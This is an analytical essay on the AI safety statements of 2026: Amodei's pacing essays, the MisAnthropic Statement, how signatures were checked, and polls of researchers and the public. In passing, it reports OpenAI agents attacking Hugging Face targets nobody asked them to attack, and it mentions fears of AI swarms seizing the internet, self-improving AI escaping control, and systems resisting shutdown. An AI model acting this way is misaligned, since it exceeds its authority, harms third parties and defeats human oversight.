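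In October, Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* against the theory that companies warn of extinction to raise their share price or win favorable rules. He said that experts without company ties are just as concerned, and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also thought such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". His point about the earlier warnings is the strongest, because the companies the leaders are accused of promoting did not yet exist.

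Coxon had no demand that other people had agreed on. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said that he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, because the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". This is a clear citation by the tests of policy influence used for the 2023 statements. But Sanders had already been calling for AI regulation, and the bill he promised might never become law.

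### Amodei's call to slow down

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI progress. The magazine Le Grand Continent published the full text in French the same day (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

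He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it difficult.
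3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compared the evaluators to the regulators who sometimes work inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators invited by a company can stay only as long as it allows them to. Even so, evaluators inside a company could notice if it began a training run it had promised not to start, a kind of check that the 2023 pause letter lacked.

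Amodei linked to the employees' July statement, which he had signed, and took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it. He also explained in the essay why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The question then, he wrote, was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would now be very valuable because researchers could learn so much from current models.

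This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but the pause letter's signatories had also wanted time to set up new regulators, auditing and ways to track large pools of computing power, none of which required a model that could deceive people. Governments could have begun that work in 2023, and Amodei was asking for some of it in 2026.

Coxon's resignation probably did not prompt Amodei's essay, though it may have affected the essay's timing or how many people read it. Both of the reasons Amodei gave are older than the resignation, and a long essay with a company commitment in it probably took more than four days to prepare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also written on 6 September, two days before Coxon's post, that racing toward self-improving AI was risky. According to Nolan, he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

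The sharpest criticism was about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing made the dangers worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei's promise that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage" gave this criticism some support. Like the agreement the employees had wanted in July, Amodei's plan could help the leading companies keep their lead. That is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would be bad for everyone else.

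### What the other companies and the White House did

Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, now head of SpaceX, both responded favorably to the essay. Agreeing that everyone should slow down is easier than giving outsiders access, and OpenAI was pressing ahead at the time. In the week of Coxon's resignation, it told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model.

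The White House rejected a slowdown in September, but on 13 October the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that six AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

The accord came within weeks of Amodei's essay and contained a similar idea. This part of his plan understandably appealed to an administration that did not want to slow down, because evaluators can watch a company without delaying it. But outside testing had been part of American policy since the voluntary commitments of 2023, so officials did not need Amodei to suggest it. Crediting him or the July signatories with the accord would call for testimony from someone who helped negotiate it.

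The United States and China also made some progress on his third step. They set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September, when Trump hosted a state visit. A hotline lets governments warn each other when something goes wrong, but the employees had asked for a tool that governments could use to slow AI down together.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories complained that Anthropic was racing to be first with self-improving AI, although the company had warned that people might lose control of such systems and that a few people might gain too much power. They accused Anthropic of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject" its attempt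 to amass power.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) somewhat understated its role at first. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that CAIS had led the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

The coalition was unusual. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a leading supporter of open models; Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long been skeptical of AI doom; and the head of the Authors Guild, whose members' main dispute with AI companies is over copyright. Three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, also signed,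 as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

People who disagreed about the danger could sign the same text because it attributes the fear to Anthropic. Those who believe that self-improving AI could escape control can object that Anthropic is building it anyway, while those who consider the danger a fantasy can object that the company frightens people with it and profits from the fear. Both can agree that Anthropic's words and actions are inconsistent. CAIS, which had united people around a danger in 2023, was now uniting them against a company. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signatory fears extinction, which the text does not mention by name.

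According to Constantin, Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but could all see the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. He also claimed that some groups agreed with the statement but were afraid to sign it. Outsiders can't check this, since a group that was afraid to sign would be unlikely to say so in public. The claim is believable, because most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many safety groups must have friends there. If it is true, the list understates how many agreed. It would also mean that some researchers were afraid to criticize a company that itself called AI dangerous, much as researchers had been afraid to call AI dangerous before CAIS set out to reduce that fear in 2023.

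### The evidence against Anthropic

CAIS backed the statement with three charges. One was that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus. Companies have to disclose the risks of their business before selling shares, so the warning is not hypocritical. Whether it is right to build the technology at all is a harder question, and Anthropic has always answered that someone less careful would build it otherwise.

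Soares responded to that answer in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He was not sure what a company should do if it really could not stop the race, but he argued that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He complained that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September interview whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead said that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Soares's standard is demanding but fair, because it accepts Anthropic's own account of its situation. By that standard, Amodei's September essay earns him some credit, but the interview counts against him.

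CAIS next charged that Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for how much protection it needs before it builds or releases a more capable model. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories said the policy was weakened quietly, which is an exaggeration, since CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered the change at the time. The newsletter criticized the change, describing a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

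The remaining charge was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft supports the statement's complaint about self-serving regulation. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

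The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the numbers in that threshold. People who worry about extinction think the danger may become obvious only when it is too late to act, so a regulator who had to show that disaster was close could rarely stop anything. The pause letter had called for developers to prove that their systems were safe, but Anthropic's draft would have required the government to prove that they were dangerous.

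Observers disagreed about how bad the rest of the draft was. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but he was not sure it was better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

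Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft had gone to only a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The critics got that concession within days, a month before CAIS's statement, by objecting to particular provisions.

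The charges hold up reasonably well, but the conclusion is harder to assess because the signatories did not say what a safe AI company would look like. If the standard is that nobody should race to build self-improving AI, OpenAI and others fail it too, and the statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. CAIS singled out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. That is a good reason to accuse Anthropic of misleading people, but it doesn't help an investor or a job applicant decide whether another company would be safer.

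Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded one of the nonprofits behind the pacing statement, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed". The two views are compatible, because the company in the lead will reach the most dangerous systems first even if it is also the most careful.

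Some signatories had commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI in 2023. Wolf's company depends on open models, which Anthropic has often warned about. These interests are relevant, as they were with the pause letter, but they don't explain why a Fields medalist or a novelist would sign.

### The share sale and Anthropic's defense

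The shares went on sale the next day as planned. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

The statement came too late to have much effect on the share sale, because large investors place their orders before trading begins. They could also have already read the prospectus's warning about humanity's survival. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. There is little reason to attribute that fall to CAIS, since investors who feared for humanity already had better reasons not to buy. The statement could do more damage to recruitment, because Anthropic says many people join it for its reputation for responsibility,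 but any effect would take longer to appear.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company in general terms, telling Nolan that it had tried to show that developers can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, answered several of the charges in more detail, though Amodei may not have been responding to the statement. He denied that his "race to the top" meant rushing to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He said he meant that Anthropic would set an example and that competition for staff and customers would push its rivals to follow.

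He admitted "a real tension" in this, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company had removed roughly this kind of promise from its written policy in February. In an essay it is only a statement of intent, and Anthropic alone would decide when the condition had been met.

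### What had changed by December

In the November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, and the delay was the most concrete step any company took that autumn. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI, which would slightly slow the self-improvement that worried him.

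The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that had called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In its model, the training delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks is 42 days, so about 5 to 7 percent of the delay would remain:

2 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.05 and 3 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.07

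The result is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its rivals can keep training. The figure is only a model's output, but it illustrates what the July signatories had said about slowing down alone. The delay might still be worth more than three days if another company copies it or if Anthropic uses it to find a serious flaw.

The timing makes the MisAnthropic Statement a possible cause of the delay. Its organizers had accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and twelve days later Anthropic announced a unilateral delay. But Amodei had been arguing for slower progress since September, and he presented the delay as a first step toward following his own principles. He also said that no incident had prompted it. He has reason to prefer that account, though nobody has offered a better-documented one. The delay doesn't closely match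 the demand of the pause letter, which had asked every lab to stop for at least six months, and in the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

His ideas about legislation had changed more. In October his company was still unsure whether pacing could become policy. By the end of November he was proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The backlash against the leaked draft is more likely to have caused this change than CAIS's statement, because the draft's critics had complained about what it left out. How strict the speed limits would be depends on wording that Congress has not yet seen.

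On the same day as Amodei's essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

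Burnham's warning closely resembles the one AI company employees gave in July, and they might have had independent checks in mind as one of the tools. The resemblance is weak evidence that they influenced him, because Britain had been hosting and promoting international talks on AI safety since 2023, and by November the heads of several AI companies were saying much the same thing. Like Rishi Sunak before him, Burnham was in no hurry to pass a law. Business Quarter (2026) reported that he wanted international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. His compact will need the support of the United States, whose president had dismissed calls for a slowdown two months earlier.

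## Who signed the statements and how signatures were checked

The statement against Anthropic, like the earlier texts, is persuasive because of who signed it. The signatures are evidence of concern only if the people listed exist, are correctly identified, and agreed to sign. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) failed to ensure this in the first hours after it released the pause letter. Later organizers used better checks, but checking signatures can't show whether the signatories' views are typical of their field.

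### The false names of March 2023

FLI collected signatures for the pause letter through an open web form. New names apparently went onto the public list before anyone had checked them, and staff deleted false ones as they noticed them. Bill Gates and Sam Altman headed the list before the press embargo lifted, though neither had signed. Altman's false signature was the most serious error, because it made him seem to be telling his own company to stop work.

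In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell describes asking FLI about the two men. Anthony Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake, and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. After the embargo lifted, Altman's name reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared at the top of the list. Someone also entered Xi Jinping's name, with a list of his medals and "People's Republic" misspelled. Yann LeCun's name appeared too, and he had to say on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cites a report in The Guardian.

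The fake signature for LeCun was more harmful than the one for Xi, which nobody was likely to believe. LeCun had signed FLI's 2015 letter on AI research, so his name was plausible, and readers could not tell the entry was fake until he objected.

In response, FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones so that its vetting could catch up. A notice on the page said that FLI had directly verified the names near the top. A Reuters reporter had confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque signed, and Max Tegmark vouched for Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari. By then some people working in AI had told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it".

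The obvious fix was to hold every name until somebody had read it. Checking each batch every hour or two would have caught Xi and Ja Rule, and FLI could have held the most famous names for a day or so while it confirmed them by email. The list would have grown more slowly during the launch, but FLI would have avoided a week of stories about fakes.

The backlog also explains why early totals disagree, since for a while the public total reflected how fast FLI could check names rather than how fast people were signing. The page showed a little over 1,100 names when FLI froze it, and The Guardian counted about 1,800 a few days later, but FLI had already claimed in its newsletter more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors by 31 March. The total stood at 31,810 in August 2026. It can also fall, because FLI deletes false entries and signatories can ask to be removed, as Ken Holstein did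 after one day.

### What later organizers checked

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) could check signatures much more easily for its extinction statement two months later, because it approached prominent experts itself. It published a selected list of about 350 people with their positions. Direct contact is the strongest of the usual checks because it confirms that the named person agreed to sign, though it doesn't show how that person understood the statement. For example, Bruce Schneier's signature was genuine, but he did not believe that AI threatened humanity with extinction.

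FLI opened its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence to everyone, and the list grew from about 700 names on the day of release to 134,015 by August 2026, too many people to contact individually. It still matters that the generals, broadcasters and scientists at the top of the list really signed. Credentials hardly matter for the rest, because the signatories wanted the public, which includes everyone, to have a say. The main risk is that one person signs many times.

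Organizers of a list that size could write to a random sample of 300 signatories, which would usually be enough to find at least one false entry if 1 percent or more were false. But many people would not answer, and the organizers would have to decide how to count them.

The employees' statement of July 2026 needed a different check because its authority came from where the signatories worked. A message from a company email address would show that the sender had an account there, but not what job they did. The site for *Pacing the Frontier* does not describe how the organizers confirmed employment. SiliconANGLE reported as fact that all 1,134 initial signatories worked at companies building frontier models. That is probably close to true, although one of them was listed as a consultant.

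Publishing names is a check, since people who find their names on a list can object, as LeCun did. The list names 867 employees, many of them well known to their colleagues, so a large number of fakes would probably have been discovered. The other 267 signed anonymously, with only an employer shown, so readers have to trust the organizers completely about those entries. Even if every anonymous entry were false, which is very unlikely, three-quarters of the list would remain.

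A list also records only where people worked when they signed. Jacob Coxon signed the employees' statement as an Anthropic employee six weeks before he announced that he had resigned.

CAIS used an open form again for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, but promised to email each person to confirm the signature. This stops a prankster from signing with someone else's real address, because the confirmation would go to the address's owner. A prankster could still create a new address in a famous person's name, so a famous person's signature needs a separate check.

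### The Oregon Petition

An earlier petition against climate policy had shown that a long list of signatories can prove little. In 1998 Arthur Robinson, a chemist in Oregon, began mailing American scientists a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit greenhouse gases. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, declaring that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic warming.

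As with Ja Rule, someone signed the petition in a celebrity's name. The card was for "Dr. Geri Halliwell", the name of a Spice Girl, and claimed a degree in microbiology. Robinson admitted that he had been duped and said that nobody could filter out a fake among thousands of signatures.

The genuine signatures were a bigger problem than the fake one in the pop star's name. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific field could sign, and by the organizers' count only 39 signatories were climatologists. Roughly ten million Americans met the requirement, so about 0.3 percent of those eligible had signed. Nearly all climate researchers could have disagreed with the signatories, even though the number of signatures suggested widespread dissent among scientists.

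Scientific American tested the list in 2001 by drawing 30 names from the roughly 1,400 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science. Of the 26 it could identify, eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they would no longer sign, three did not remember it, one had died, and five did not reply. Only one of the eleven who still agreed was an active climate researcher.

The AI statements have stronger expert support than the Oregon Petition, which lacked the backing from leading climate scientists that the extinction statement received from many of the most cited AI researchers. But the pause letter and the 2025 call share the petition's main weakness, since a large number of signatures from an enormous pool of eligible people reveals little about what those people think overall. Earlier AI letters also had a mix of signatories. Researchers in AI or robotics made up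 about 15 percent of the first 20,171 signatories of the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, and 31 percent of those who endorsed the Asilomar principles.

### Who signed the employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* is the easiest statement to analyze because its signature list gives employers and the pool is small enough to count. The signature figures below come from a copy made on its release day, 28 July 2026. The staff totals are LinkedIn figures that Andrew Trask gathered the same day and Mowshowitz reproduced.

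| Employer | Signatures | Share of the list | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 (labeled Google / DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | not counted | not known |
| Others | 18 | 2% | not counted | not known |

Anthropic employees made up almost half of the signatories but only about a fifth of the staff at the three companies Trask counted. The list therefore reflects opinion at Anthropic better than opinion at Google. Google's percentage would also be lower if it covered the whole company, which employs well over 100,000 people. At least one signatory worked in Google Cloud's media and entertainment business rather than in AI research.

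The share of research staff who signed would be a better measure than the share of all staff, but the companies do not publish how many researchers they employ. If only a third of Anthropic's employees were researchers, and all of the company's signatories were among them, about 29 percent of its researchers would have signed. The true share would be lower, because Anthropic's signatories also included a recruiter and several people in sales. The list also includes a labor economist at OpenAI and a content producer at Meta, so press reports that described all the signatories as researchers were wrong.

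Senior people signed at a much higher rate than the table suggests. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4 percent of the biggest names had signed, and thought the organizers had concentrated on them. Focusing on senior people was sensible if the aim was to show that the people in charge were worried, but it makes the list less useful as a sample, because someone who did not sign may have disagreed or may never have been invited.

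The list also grew slowly after the first day. It had passed 1,200 names by 29 July, according to Fortune, and the site for *Pacing the Frontier* showed 1,386 in September. More than four-fifths of those 1,386 people had signed by the end of launch day, so the organizers must have done most of their recruiting beforehand. The final count is a better measure of the reach of that recruiting than of later changes in opinion.

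### Discipline, country and sex

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown of the signatories of any of the five main texts by discipline, country and sex. Struckman and Kupiec's 2023 interviews covered a range of countries and professions, but were far too few to describe the whole list.

CAIS displays the names of about 90 of the more than 1,000 signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which give a rough idea of who signed it. They include about a dozen mathematicians, eight philosophers, several law professors and novelists, and the founders or heads of three PauseAI groups, which campaign for a halt to AI development. AI researchers are a minority. That need not count against the statement, because it concerns a company's honesty, which a law professor can judge as well as a computer scientist.

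The best description of the field to compare with these lists is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London. Men made up 81 percent of the respondents and women 18 percent. A quarter worked in the United States, 11 percent in Britain and 8 percent in China, and 77 percent worked at universities or research organizations. By contrast, the signatories of the employees' statement all came from companies, almost all from four American ones. The statement provides no information about researchers in Beijing, whose cooperation the signatories' plan would need. The survey probably undercounts them too, because it was available only in English.

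### What surveys of AI researchers show

Signing a statement is voluntary, and people who volunteer can differ greatly from their colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at about 50 percent. The median AI researcher had given 5 percent in a 2023 survey. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who go to a talk on existential risk are clearly not typical.

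Surveys reduce this problem by inviting people whether or not they care about the subject, but they don't remove it, because most of those invited never answer:

| Survey | Invited | Usable replies | Share of those invited | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | About 14% | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment: 5% |
| University College London, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% | 3% are most worried about existential risk |
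| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |

The first survey came from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. The 5 percent median comes from 1,321 people who answered one version of the question. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These results suggest that the signatories of the extinction statement did not hold a fringe view.

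Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the scientific association AAAI, thinks the survey is skewed. He was invited to take it but declined after reading the questions because he thought many came from an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other skeptics also declined, the survey overstates concern. Despite his doubts, Dietterich signed the MisAnthropic Statement in 2026.

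O'Donovan and colleagues tried to avoid steering people by asking an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent concerned alignment and control. They concluded that public debate gives extinction far more prominence than researchers do.

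That is a fair conclusion about priorities, but it doesn't contradict the earlier survey. A researcher could think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and sign the 2023 statement, yet still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The result does weaken the claim that the signatories' fears are the field's chief concern.

The low response rate probably doesn't change this result much. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and only about 4 percent of those invited gave usable replies. If the researchers most worried about extinction were half as likely as others to reply, their true share would be about 6 percent, still well below the share most worried about malicious use.

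In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, 41 percent expected both high risks and high benefits, a view close in tone to the employees' statement. Only 21 percent of the public held that view.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) mostly emailed people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to. Of respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent thought those risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but smaller than generally claimed.

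Professions differed widely on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement that they are, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about 10 safety researchers and 18 people from industry took part, so their averages are rough. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being shut down. He suggests better explanations would help. But people who already find an argument convincing are more likely to learn its vocabulary, so the survey can't show that knowledge causes worry.

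Opinion may have moved since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This position goes well beyond what the company employees requested in July. In the 2024 University College London survey, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025).

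Fewer people opposed maximum speed in 2024 than wanted a slowdown in 2026, even though wanting a slowdown is the stronger position. Either researchers became much more cautious in those two years, while AI began to do a growing share of their work, or the newer survey sampled a more worried group.

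## What surveys and experiments show about effects on opinion

Whether the warnings about AI changed anyone's opinion is a separate question from how many people agree with them or how much attention they attracted. People can agree with a statement that never influenced them, or hear about one without changing their minds.

A single poll can measure agreement with a warning, and counts of searches or news stories can measure attention to it. Measuring whether the warning changed people's minds requires a comparison group, because nobody can directly observe what the same people would have thought if they had never seen it. Researchers get closest by choosing at random who sees the warning and comparing that group's answers with everyone else's. Random choice makes the groups alike except for chance differences, so if the gap in their answers is too large to be due to chance, the warning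 caused it.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

Three days after the extinction statement came out, the research organization Rethink Priorities began asking Americans online whether they agreed with it. The organization estimated from 2,407 usable answers, adjusted to match the population, that 59 percent of US adults agreed and 26 percent disagreed.

About 68 percent of respondents said that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 averaged 26 percent, but the median was 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. Respondents could give these answers and still agree with the statement, because it does not specify how large the risk is.

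Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies. A person could also favor strict rules for AI but think it absurd to compare AI with nuclear war.

Other polls using the same sentence got different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Age may explain part of the gap. Rethink Priorities had found that 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to disagree, although most of them still agreed.

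To find out why people disagreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to a new sample and asked for reasons. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36 percent of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change, which the statement does not mention. Another 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet. Some said AI would always do what its programmers told it to.

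Many people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". They had taken "alongside" to mean that the risks were equally severe. CAIS might have won more agreement by leaving the comparison out, but some readers might then have thought the statement was about milder harms, such as job losses. An experiment that showed each version to a random group could test both possibilities cheaply.

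### Polls on extinction in 2025 and 2026

No national poll since 2023 seems to have repeated the exact sentence. The closest substitute is a YouGov question about how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov first asked it in early April 2023, YouGov (2025) repeated it twice, and YouGov (2026) asked it again the following spring. The table compares the results with two broader measures. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, and Gallup (2026) asks whether AI does more harm than good.

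| Answer, US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | not asked | 46% (April) | no figure | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December) | 52% (August) | 51% (August) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| AI does more harm than good | no figure | 40% | no figure | 31% | 39% |

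By spring 2026, concern about extinction had returned to its level just after the pause letter, but opinion had begun to split along political lines. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had lived through the same public warnings, so if the warnings caused the rise, they did so only among liberals. Hostility to the Trump administration's AI policy explains the rise at least as well.

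Other polls from 2026 show how much the wording matters. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026), a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, found that 27 percent called human extinction from AI likely. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

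These figures would probably differ even if all the polls had been taken on the same day, because a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. They do not by themselves show a surge after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. People are especially ready to say they are "concerned". In April 2023, a quarter of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race.

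Support for slowing AI down is broad, but it depends just as much on how the question is asked. Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A month earlier, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) had reported a large majority for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll had also found majorities for policies that were hard to reconcile.

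### Whether the statements attracted attention

The 2023 statements easily made the news, but few people seem to have looked for more information. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots.

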